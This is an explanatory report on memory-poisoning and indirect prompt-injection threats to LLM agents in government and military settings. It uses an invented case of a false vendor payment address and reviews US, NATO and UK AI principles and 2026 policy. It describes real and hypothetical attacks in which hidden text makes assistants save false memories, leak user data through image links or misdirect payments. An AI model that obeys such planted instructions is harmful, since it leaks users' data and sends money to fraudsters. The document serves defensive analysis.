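# Securing LLM agents with persistent memory in government and military use: the threats, the ethical principles and the technical controls

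## How an agent with persistent memory works and how it is attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a database or an ordering system, which it calls in several steps to carry out a task. Some agents also have persistent memory, which means they save text or data in one session and load it in later ones. Memory makes an agent more useful because users don't have to repeat their preferences and procedures in every session. It also gives outsiders a lasting way to influence the agent. If an agent saves a false statement from an email or a web page, the statement can affect what the agent does weeks later, even in a session where it doesn't read that email or page. For a government or military body, the danger is greatest where the agent can spend money, change records or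 pass on information.

### The model, its context window and its tools

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM as a function from one sequence of tokens to another. The input to a single call is the model's context, and the context window is the maximum length of that input. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has a context window of 1,000,000 tokens. The model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context, so last week's conversation affects today's answer only if something puts it back into the context.

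A model on its own can only produce text. To let it act, developers wrap it in software that offers tools, which are ordinary programs for reading files, searching a mailbox or submitting a form. The software puts a description of each tool in the context. When the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call. One user message can set off dozens of rounds. Every context begins with the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions from the developer.

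The model, software and tools make up the agent. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, adds that an agent pursues its goals "with little to no human oversight". In the loop just described, no person checks a tool result before it enters the context.

Long sessions can outgrow the window. The agent then replaces the history with a shorter summary (called compaction) and may save that summary. A bigger window does not give an agent persistent memory. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that the contents of a window do not carry over to later sessions unless they are saved.

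### One session in a supply office

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A supply office on a military base uses an agent to reorder routine goods. The agent can read email from vendors, keep notes between sessions and place orders of up to 5,000 dollars each without a human signature. Every order form has a field for the vendor's payment address, meaning the account to which the base sends the money. On a Monday a clerk asks for twenty boxes of work gloves from the usual vendor. The session runs like this:

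1. The agent loads memory. The software selects notes from earlier sessions, for instance that the office prefers coated gloves, and places them in the context.
2. The agent reads the clerk's request.
3. The agent calls tools. It checks the stock list, then searches the mailbox for current prices. The newest message under the vendor's name claims that the payment address has changed. The claim is false. The agent fills in the order form and submits it.
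4. The agent answers the clerk that it has placed the order.
5. The agent saves what seems worth keeping: the new price, the delivery time and the "changed" payment address.

The first two steps often overlap, because many agents search their notes using the words of the request. Some agents load memory once at the start of a task and others go back to it repeatedly, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*.

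Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, reduce the memory of such an agent to three parts. S is the store, which holds the memory records (one record is one stored item, such as a fact or a summary). W is the write function, which turns something in the context into a change to the store. R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some of the records. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a test suite for memory attacks, describe how the store changes from session to session:

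M_t = U(M_{t-1}, session t)

Here M_t is the content of the store after session t, and M_0 is an empty store. U is everything the memory system does when it saves, including W and any merging or rewriting of older records. Session t begins with R(M_{t-1}, x_t), the records that retrieval returns for the request x_t from the store as it stood after the previous session.

After three sessions, the store is M_3 = U(U(U(M_0, session 1), session 2), session 3), so an email from session 1 can still affect session 4, even though U has processed the store twice more since then. Loaded records also create a feedback loop, because they influence the agent's actions, which are themselves part of "session t". Suppose the agent loads the false payment address, places an order with it and then saves a note about the successful order. The store now holds two bad records, and deleting the first leaves the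 second in place. Yang and colleagues call this propagation, as opposed to the persistence of the original record.

### What the store holds

Dash and colleagues, building on Hu and colleagues, sort long-term memory by its content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a vendor's payment address. Experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes, such as a record that the office's last glove order was rejected because the form lacked a cost code, then accepted once the agent added it. Procedural memory holds skills, which are procedures that the agent loads and follows when a task seems to match. The supply agent might have a restocking skill with steps for checking the shelf count, comparing prices and filling in the form.

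Other authors divide memory in much the same way but use different terms. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles product returns. The returns policy is "semantic" memory, each past request is an "episodic" record, and the script for processing a return is procedural memory.

One false claim can be stored as any of these types of memory. The vendor's email may be stored as a fact (the address), an experience (last week's order to that address went through) or a step in a skill (enter that address for this vendor). Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does, while a fact only informs it. Stored notes can also state a claim more firmly than the user did, as sometimes happened in an experiment that Lin and colleagues describe. An email that says "our address has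 changed" easily becomes a bare entry with an account number.

### Three threats and how they connect

In an indirect prompt injection, the agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. An attacker can do this without interacting with the agent directly, by placing the instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will open.

Tool misuse means getting an agent to use its legitimate permissions for an attacker's purpose. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break the tool. Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gives the two separate entries in its list for agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's tool misuse entry also covers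 accidents caused by ambiguous prompts.

An injection can cause tool misuse immediately, as when the agent reads an email and sends money to the wrong account within the same minute. The misuse can also come later. Because the agent can save records, a hidden instruction may make it write to memory instead of making a payment. The record stays in the store until a later session retrieves it, and only then does the agent misuse a tool. Dash and colleagues note that this delayed attack works only if the agent saves something, the saved content is what the attacker needs, and a later session loads it and acts on it. Researchers measure these steps separately because an attack can fail at any of them. Dash and colleagues count four write routes by which an attacker can get the agent to save something, ranging from direct commands to learned procedures.

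An attacker can poison an agent's memory without injecting instructions. The vendor's email in the example could state something false in ordinary business language, and an agent whose job includes keeping vendor details up to date may well save it.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and showed that it can survive a reset. Their test agent saved part of an injected text in a simple store, behaved normally after a restart, and was influenced by the text again once the user asked it to read its last conversation. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, planted records that an agent would retrieve when a request contained a chosen trigger phrase, but they assumed that the attacker can write to the store directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only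 Interaction*, removed that requirement. Their attack, MINJA, uses only ordinary queries, though it relies on a memory bank that all users share. A fraudulent vendor has neither database access nor a user account, but Lin and colleagues cite a later attack in which the attacker controls only a web page that the agent visits.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A model processes the clerk's request, the system prompt, the loaded notes and the vendor's email as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers around each part to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. These markers are also tokens, and the model has learned to give them weight, but nothing forces it to obey them.

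Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this remedy does not work for LLMs because they only predict the next token from the text so far, with no such separation to enforce. He suggests limiting what the model can do and treating it as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that outsiders may always be able to trick.

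Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same vector whether an officer or a stranger wrote it. Suppose a detector must decide from the model's internal numbers alone whether a piece of text is trusted, and that trusted and untrusted text are equally common. Its lowest possible error rate is

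P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect detector misjudges one piece in twenty. The error reaches zero only if the two kinds never overlap.

The overlap is obvious for single tokens. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, the same overlap for the internal states deeper in the network, which take in the surrounding text. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show how often attacks succeed in practice. It applies only to decisions the model itself makes, not to those made by separate code, such as whether a payment or a memory write may go ahead.

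In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to use a model's internal states to identify which role the model assigns to a piece of text. In one test, they marked text written in the style of the model's own reasoning as user input. The classifier gave an 85% probability that the text was the model's reasoning and a 2% probability that it was user input, so the style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

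Memory makes the confusion worse. The vendor's email at least carries a marker showing that it came from a tool. Once the agent has saved the email's content, the next session loads it as one of the agent's own notes, and Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track where a record came from. Better separation of instructions from data would not help against the plain lie about the payment address, because that email contains no instruction to catch and the agent has no reason to doubt the sender.

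### The same email with and without memory

Suppose the office orders from this vendor every Monday, at the full 5,000 dollars. If the agent has no persistent memory, it sends the first payment to the wrong account and the base loses 5,000 dollars. The following Monday, the agent starts afresh and takes the payment address from the vendor register. It can repeat the mistake only if it reads the email again, so the mailbox is a kind of memory, but deleting the email prevents a repeat.

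With memory, the agent loads the false address every week. The real vendor may take three months to chase its unpaid invoices, and by then twelve orders, each within the agent's limit, have cost the base 60,000 dollars. Deleting the email in week two does not prevent this. Watching the later sessions closely does not help either, because they contain only a routine request, a note from the agent's own store and an order that matches the note. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email falsely presents forwarding invoices as the user's preference. An agent that has stored this "preference" may go on to leak every later invoice, rather than the single invoice that an agent without memory may leak.

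The order limit does not cap the loss either. In week five, an accountant preparing a $200,000 contract with the same vendor asks the agent for the payment address. The agent gives the address stored in its notes, and the accountant makes the payment by hand.

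## What the ethical principles ask for and where they stop

An official who has to approve an agent like the one in the supply office, or answer for its losses, will find lists of ethical principles at the top of the rules on military AI. The US Defense Department adopted its list in 2020, NATO in 2021 and the UK Ministry of Defence in 2022. All three predate the 2023 paper in which Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, so they can't be expected to name the attack. Their wording may still cover the attack, though it mostly addresses how a system is built and tested and is vague about the information the system takes in afterwards.

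Anyone searching for the current American rules needs to search for both "AI" and "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred name for artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

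### The official texts

The American list came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. It recommended five principles, which in shorthand are responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department announced their adoption on 24 February 2020, and the JAIC's *AI Ethical Principles* confirms that they apply to non-combat functions as well as combat, so an order for gloves counts. (The JAIC, or Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was the Pentagon's AI office at the time.)

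The JAIC's *A Closer Look* gives the official wording, with one sentence for each principle. Security appears only under "reliable", which commits the department to testing the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of its AI within explicit, well-defined uses and across the whole life cycle. "Responsible" means that staff use appropriate judgement and care and remain answerable for the system. "Equitable" means reducing unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, "data sources" and design. "Governable" means that the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can "disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves.

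NATO has six principles. Its versions of "reliable" and "governable" closely follow the American wording, and it adds lawfulness. Unlike the American list, the NATO strategy also covers attackers. Allies must strive to protect their AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage" and should develop security certification requirements, such as threat analysis frameworks and security audits. A later revision addresses generative AI and refers back to the same six principles.

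The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The reliability principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and the word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the ministry. The ministry also wants regular review and testing of performance, particularly as systems "learn and evolve over time". That phrase fits an agent that takes notes, although the ministry may well have been thinking of retraining.

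*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued as Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, is the main text for civilian agencies. It sets management duties for the executive branch. The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or strategic assets. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact and then keep monitoring it. The monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system after deployment and changes to "associated data". An agent's memory store is data that changes after deployment whenever a session saves something, so the monitoring duty comes closer to addressing memory poisoning than any of the five American principles.

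Vought's memorandum also has several exceptions. It does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and the same officer can waive a practice for a specific application if following it would unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum could apply to the supply agent, because unclassified business applications such as logistics can count as ordinary systems under the statutory definition of a national security system. But buying gloves probably isn't high-impact, in which case the monitoring duty would not apply, even though the agent can send 5,000 dollars a week to a stranger.

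### The false payment address under the five US principles

Of the principles, "reliable" helps the most. The supply agent has a well-defined use, which is reordering routine goods. The accountant who asked it for a payment address for a $200,000 contract went outside that use, and an office that took the principle seriously would have stopped the agent from answering or told staff not to ask. The principle is harder to apply to the weekly glove orders, because every order was within the defined use and the agent would have passed a test of whether it could fill in an order form correctly.

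Test results depend heavily on what is in the memory store at the time. On the day before the agent enters service, the store is empty or holds a few harmless records. Five weeks later the model, software and tools may be the same, yet the agent sends money to a different account because of one line in its notes. A pass with an empty store is therefore weak evidence about the agent in use. The commitment to test across the whole life cycle suggests repeat testing, but it sets no interval and leaves open whether testers may attack the store first. If the office tests once a year and orders every Monday, the store can change about fifty times between tests.

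Whether "traceable" covers the origin of a memory record depends on what "data sources" means. Read broadly, the term covers everything that feeds the system, including an email that arrives while the agent is in use. The context suggests a narrower meaning, because the term is listed with methodologies, design procedure and documentation, which developers produce before a system enters service. Vought's definition also supports the narrower meaning. It describes traceability as the ability to track and internally audit the datasets used for AI, and a single sentence that the agent copied from a vendor's email would hardly count as a dataset.

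Dash and colleagues found that current memory systems have no robust way to track where a record came from, so even the generous reading would be hard to satisfy with present products. Derived records make it harder still. The immediate source of the agent's note about a successful order is the agent's own action, which looks legitimate, so an auditor needs the full chain of sources back to the email.

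"Responsible" relies on human judgement, which depends on the information a person has. Suppose that the office abolishes the 5,000-dollar allowance and makes a clerk sign every order. The clerk sees an unfamiliar account number and sensibly asks the agent where it comes from. The agent checks its notes and replies that this is the vendor's current payment address. The form matches the notes, so the clerk signs. Because both come from the agent, comparing them can't reveal the fraud, and the base would still lose the same 60,000 dollars over twelve signed orders. Checking the vendor register or calling the telephone number in the original contract would expose the fraud in the first week.

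The British rules come closest to addressing this problem. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that implements the British principles, warns that credible but wrong output from a language model may mislead operators into poor decisions. It says that where AI advises an operator, staff should identify alternative sources of information and where those come from. This is a recommendation, because the directive uses "should" for good practice and "must" for duties.

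The power to switch a system off, which is the core of "governable", has two weaknesses here. First, the American text applies it to systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", but an agent that pays the address on file for goods a clerk has requested is doing what its designers intended. Nobody has a reason to switch it off until the real vendor complains. Second, switching the agent off stops the payments but leaves the false record in the store, where the next session can use it. Deactivation contains the damage and gives staff time, but they still have to find and remove the record and anything the agent has since derived from it.

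NATO's wording is a little more helpful because it allows for "steps, such as" disengagement or deactivation, which leaves room for cleaning the memory store. An office could also switch off the memory and keep the agent running, though it would then have to repeat its preferences every week. That is a nuisance in the gloves example, but the choice between a poisoned memory and no memory could be serious for a unit that has come to depend on its agent during an operation.

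"Equitable" is the principle least related to security, but it is still relevant. An attacker who gets an agent to note that a rival delivers late, or that the office prefers a certain brand, biases every later purchase. The department would certainly not have intended that bias. But people usually look for bias in training data, and the principle leaves unclear whether the same review should cover a preference the agent picked up from an email.

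The table below turns each principle into something a tester could check. The requirements in the last column are proposals for applying the principles to memory, and none comes from an official text.

| Principle | Threat it touches | What it leaves unspecified | A requirement that could be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | A person approves an action because a poisoned note supports it | Which independent source the person must consult, and who answers for the content of the store | Testers plant false payment addresses. Approvers, who see the vendor register beside the agent's answer, must catch an agreed share of them. One named person owns the store |
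| Equitable | Planted claims steer the agent towards or away from a vendor | Whether bias from memory counts along with bias from training | Testers give the agent equal offers, with its store loaded and with an empty store. Staff can trace any difference in its choices to records that a person has confirmed |
| Traceable | A false record has no visible origin | Whether "data sources" includes text that the agent reads in service | For any record that an auditor picks at random, staff produce the original message, the session and the approver. This includes records that the agent derived from others |
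| Reliable | Injection, poisoning and tool misuse occur within the defined use | What the store holds during the test, how often testers repeat it and what counts as a pass | Testers attack over several sessions through the channels open to outsiders, and report the write rate, the retrieval rate and the later-action rate. They repeat the test whenever the model changes |
| Governable | A poisoned record survives a shutdown | What happens to the store at shutdown, and how fast staff must repair it | In a drill, staff find and remove a planted record and everything derived from it within a set time. After a restart the agent no longer acts on it |

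### The argument over principles

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known case against relying on such lists in his 2019 paper *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. He compared AI development with medicine, where ethical principles do shape conduct, and found that AI development lacked four things medicine has: common aims and a duty of loyalty to the people affected, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

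Armed forces fit the comparison better than software companies do. They have professional traditions, a chain of command and a legal system that can punish an officer for negligence. But they lack a proven method for putting the principles into practice, at least for agents with persistent memory. If a commander orders a supply office to keep its agent traceable, nobody in the office will know whether that means filing the model's documentation or logging the origin of every note the agent saves.

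Critics of more recent policy concentrate on verification. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by the former national security officials Nguyen and Horowitz, discusses a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that sets out its own list of desirable qualities for AI. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the US signals intelligence service, the National Security Agency (NSA), holds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher and dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service".

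Defenders reply that the principles assign responsibility and that other documents are supposed to cover what they leave out. The history supports this reply. The Defense Innovation Board proposed its five principles with a set of recommended actions. The Pentagon issued its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway in 2022, and Vought still listed that strategy in April 2025 among the existing guidelines for national security systems. NATO (2022) set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help members put its principles into practice.

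The best evidence for the defenders is the British directive of 2024, which expands "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" into numbered duties. Project teams must analyse security threats to the system, and the ministry recommends that they include supply chains and data chains. They must tell the risk owner about every remaining vulnerability, and look for security risks specific to AI (the directive's example is data poisoning) and for misleading inputs that cause wrong outputs. They must also record the provenance of data from collection until the AI takes it in, and keep all data that influences the AI's output under configuration management, which means tracking and approving every change. If the supply office had done this with its agent's notes, someone would have had to approve the false payment address before it could affect an order.

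It is less clear that the duty extends to the notes. The two rules on provenance and configuration management are in a chapter on data for machine learning, which the ministry divides into training, test and verification data. A note that an agent writes for itself in service is none of these, so a supplier could argue in good faith that the chapter does not apply. The phrase about all data that influences the output supports the opposite view. An official who wants to hold a supplier to that reading would be wise to put it in the contract. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply must understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) has since assessed the maturity of the ministry's own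 responsible AI practices.

For persistent memory, enforcement is probably the smaller part of the problem. If the Pentagon strictly enforced "traceable" and cancelled contracts over missing paperwork, the supply agent's developer could hand over impeccable records of the training data, design and test methods, and the agent would still keep paying the fraudster. Enforcement helps only once someone has specified that the agent's notes are part of the system. Mittelstadt's point about missing methods applies fully here, and the defenders are right that the remedy lies in the directives, contracts and test plans below the principles.

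### Speed, waivers and the policy of 2026

American policy on that lower level changed direction on 9 January, when the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. His central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with vendors for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and meeting that deadline becomes a primary criterion for buying models. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must also eliminate "blockers" in areas that include testing, certification and authorisations to operate (the formal decisions that let a system into service).

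The memorandum also has a section headed "Responsible AI", but the phrase has a new meaning there. In that section, Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning", orders benchmarks for model objectivity and requires contracts to permit "any lawful use". The section does not cover the origin of data, testing over the life cycle or the power to deactivate systems.

The 30-day rule affects memory because an agent's store stays in place when its model is replaced. An agent may carry a year of notes from one model to the next, and the new model may act on a record that the old one ignored. Testing the old model with that store cannot rule this out, so each change calls for a new test, and the rule leaves less time to run it. In the rule's favor, Hegseth writes that frontier models are becoming more robust every day, and an office stuck with a model several years old may be easier to attack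 than one with a new model. The extent to which better models make poisoning less successful has to be measured.

Waivers threaten the principles more directly. The board can waive the 2020 list and most of the documents that carry it out, because they are departmental policy, but it cannot waive the security provisions that Congress has written into the annual defence act, which are statute.

The strategy does include some work on security. One of its seven lead projects, Enterprise Agents, is to produce a playbook for "rapid and secure" development of agents. Hegseth also requires open, modular designs that let outside firms replace single components. This could help an office replace a vendor's memory store with one that records where each note came from.

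The scale is also new. The department plans to give its three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at all classification levels through the platform GenAI.mil. By April 2026, users had built roughly 100,000 agents of their own with the platform's Agent Designer tool. If only one in a hundred of these kept notes between sessions, there would still be a thousand separate memory stores. A principle that relies on "relevant personnel" to understand a system works only if somebody knows the system exists, and the only person who knows about a user-built agent may be someone who has since moved to another base.

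As far as the public record shows, the 2020 principles formally remain in place. The January memorandum neither names nor withdraws them. The Department of Defense's original announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, now carries a notice that it belongs to a "historical collection", but that notice is a label for old web pages and does not repeal the principles. Vought encourages agencies to continue implementing their own AI principles wherever these do not conflict with his memorandum. Hegseth, however, has ordered the AI office to bring all existing guidance into line with his directives. A programme manager with a 30-day deadline can therefore cite a more recent order than an auditor who invokes "traceable".

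In June the president issued *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), which replaces a Biden administration memorandum and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not mention the 2020 principles. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, still sees more continuity than change in it, notably in its insistence that commanders remain accountable. His main doubt is whether the administration will carry it out.

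The new vocabulary suits a poisoned memory better in one respect. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take "corrective action as needed", and correcting a memory store fits that definition better than it fits the off switch of 2020. Agencies must also ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can materially modify an AI system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz connect this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and its obvious target is a supplier that might disable or alter its own product. But the clause may cover more than its drafters intended, because a fraudster who changes where an agent sends money with one email has also modified the system without the government's knowledge. An official could reasonably cite it when asking a supplier to show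 that outsiders cannot write to an agent's memory unnoticed.

The June memorandum leaves the detail to other documents. A governance policy for AI in national security systems was due by 3 September, and drafts of baseline security practices and standard test methods were due by 3 October. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include detecting, remediating and recovering from adversarial attacks on AI systems, but its public text uses the term nowhere else. It therefore places no explicit duty on any agency to have a plan for remediating and recovering from such attacks.

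## Finding every route by which outside text enters memory

An official who wants to hold a supplier to any of these duties first has to know how text gets into the agent's memory. In the supply office, the false payment address came in by email, but it could also have come in through a web page, an attachment or an installed program. A map of the agent records all of these routes. Without one, an office may guard its notes database and never notice that the same false claim is also in a saved summary.

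### How to draw the map

The work starts at the stores and goes backwards to the people and programs that can fill them.

1. List every store. A store is anything that survives a restart and can end up in the model's context. Databases and note files are the obvious ones. Skills, saved summaries and instruction files (text that the agent loads in every session as standing orders) also count, and so do the settings that control what the agent loads.
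2. List the sources that can reach each store. The trade publication ITPro names support tickets, email footers, chat messages, shared documents, PDFs with hidden text and knowledge-base articles, and it warns that attackers may plant fake vendors and fake approval chains. The agent's own records belong on the list too, because it may summarise or copy them.
3. Find the trigger for each write, meaning the event that makes it happen.
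4. Find out who or what decides the content. It may be a person, the model, a summary prompt or a program that never consults the model.
5. Note how the record gets back into the context. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, loads a record only when it calls a search tool.

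Documentation and configuration files answer many of these questions, but they describe what the developer intended, so the office also uses harmless markers to test what the agent actually does. It puts a different made-up statement into each source, such as an invented nickname for a warehouse, and gives the agent an ordinary task. It then compares every file and database with a copy made before the session. Some runs have to be long enough to cause compaction, and some have to end in a completed order, because the test won't exercise those routes otherwise. A marker that turns up in a store proves that a route exists, but one run without any is only weak evidence that there is no route, since the model may behave differently next time.

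The comparison has to cover meaning as well as wording. Dash and colleagues describe an attack as a triple (x, C, t), where x is the text the attacker supplies, C is the write route and t is the content the attacker wants in the store. The attack succeeds if the store then contains t or a paraphrase of it. In the supply office, x is the vendor's email and t is the claim that a certain account belongs to the vendor. The agent can save t in words that appear nowhere in x, so a search for the email's own sentences would find nothing.

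The four routes that Dash and colleagues identify differ in what triggers a write and who decides its content. Each has a decision function φ, which takes the context and returns 1 (save) or 0 (don't save). For a direct instruction, φ returns 1 when the model detects an order to save, which also supplies the content. For a retention rule, a compaction or a learned procedure, the result depends on the model's judgement, so Dash and colleagues call these inferred writes. The source of the text doesn't determine its route. If a clerk asks the agent to turn last week's order into a skill, that is a direct instruction, even though the result is a procedure.

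Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who can only place text where the agent will read it. This attacker can't edit the memory store, pose as the user or see the agent's reasoning, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on. They also leave out stores that several users share. These limits suit a study of the model's behaviour, but a map of entry routes has to cover more, because some of the real cases below fall outside them.

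### Direct instructions

Users need a way to tell an agent to remember something. The clerk might ask it to note that the loading dock closes at noon on Fridays, and the agent saves the sentence without checking whether it is true or useful. An email containing a similar instruction can trigger the same write.

Three of the nine weaknesses that Dash and colleagues list make this possible. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. All sources share one context, so text from an email can influence a decision about memory. And when the model decides to save something, the software usually writes it to memory without checking it.

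Two classes of attack use this route. In explicit command insertion, the attacker hides an order in a page, document or message that tells the agent to save something to memory. The order may be worded as a plain command or as a report of the user's standing wish. In conditional command insertion, the order takes effect only after the user gives an everyday reply, such as agreeing to an offer of more information.

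The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the explicit version on ChatGPT. His September 2024 post on the blog Embrace The Red, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, describes an attack on the macOS app that began when the user opened an untrusted website or document. Hidden text there made ChatGPT call its memory tool and save an instruction for all future chats. From then on, ChatGPT included an image from the attacker's server in its replies and put the user's data into the image's web address. When the app fetched the image, the server received the data. The image could be invisible. Because every new chat loaded the memory, the leak continued after the user closed the original conversation.

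In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could plant false memories, and the company closed the ticket as a matter of model safety rather than security. In June he sent a demonstration of the whole chain, including the data theft. In September OpenAI closed the image channel in version 1.2024.247 of the app but left the write route open. Rehberger noted that a website or document could still save arbitrary memories, so an office would have been wrong to mark the route as fixed on its map.

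Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (February 2025) demonstrates the conditional version of the attack on Google's Gemini, which generally refused to call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while it was processing untrusted data. The user asked for a summary of a document, and hidden text in the document made Gemini end its summary with a question and a conditional order to save certain facts. When the user answered the question, Gemini treated the answer as the user's own request and saved the facts. The planted memories were harmless. They included claims that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat, and Gemini repeated the false age when asked.

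Google assessed both the likelihood and the impact as low. Part of its case is reasonable, since the attack needs a user who opens the document and keeps talking, and Gemini displays a notice with a link whenever it saves a memory. But the notice helps only if the user reads it, and a clerk who answers dozens of routine questions a day may not. Rehberger had reported the delayed technique more than a year before he applied it to memory. According to Techzine, Google responded to an earlier data-theft attack by restricting links in Gemini's output, but then took no further steps against delayed tool calls. In his February post, Rehberger reported no fix but said the product team might still make one.

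A researcher demonstrated both of these on his own account. Microsoft found attacks in use, which it described on 10 February 2026 and called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Companies had put buttons on their websites that offered to summarise a page with AI. Each button was a link that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies. These were real businesses, including a security vendor, in fields such as health, finance and legal services. Some of the requests inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools generate the links, so companies need no technical skill to use this method.

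The 50 examples show that companies tried this, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it worked. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time. Its story of a finance chief who signs a contract on poisoned advice is hypothetical. Microsoft also reports that several earlier behaviours no longer work in Copilot, where it filters prompts, separates user instructions from outside content and lets users view and delete saved memories.

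The channel matters for the map because the request arrives as the user's own message, so software that distrusts web pages and emails may let it through. Dash and colleagues exclude such cases because they assume the attacker cannot use the user's channel. A vendor's newsletter could bring a button with a pre-filled link into the supply office. If the agent accepts such links, "messages from the clerk" is a source that outsiders can partly write.

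### Retention rules

Many agents have a rule in their system prompt to save whatever seems relevant or important, so anything they read during a task can trigger a write to memory. The model selects what to save under that rule and words the record. The supply agent saved the false payment address this way, without being ordered to.

The main weakness on this route is that the rule is vague. Software can't enforce a limit on what counts as "relevant", and Dash and colleagues found wording of this kind in OpenClaw's prompt. A second weakness is that once several sources share a model's context, the model no longer reliably distinguishes which source a claim came from, so it can give a stranger's statement as much weight as the clerk's. This route also lacks a check before storage.

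An attacker can exploit the rule with a policy-conformant fact, a false statement that looks like knowledge worth keeping. It may concern the world, such as a payment address or an office procedure, or the user, such as a claim that the office has dropped a certain check. The attacker can instead plant a false precedent by imitating the agent's own records of past work, with a task, the approach taken and a successful result, and including the harmful step in the approach. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, the agent reads a log of a data-processing job that includes fetching a settings file from an outside address. It saves the log as past experience and fetches the file from that address the next time it does the job. Similarly, a fraudster could send the supply office an "order history" in which ten earlier payments went smoothly to the wrong account.

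Attacks on this route usually contain no suspicious wording. Dash and colleagues call them weak-signal attacks, as opposed to strong-signal attacks, whose raw text contains something a classifier could learn to recognise, such as an order to save, a condition or heavy repetition. A filter can look for hidden orders without knowing anything about the office, but to catch a false account number it would need the true one. Individual texts may not fit the label for their class. Repetition counts as a strong signal, but Dash and colleagues' test set includes versions in which each repeated claim matches the style of the surrounding passage.

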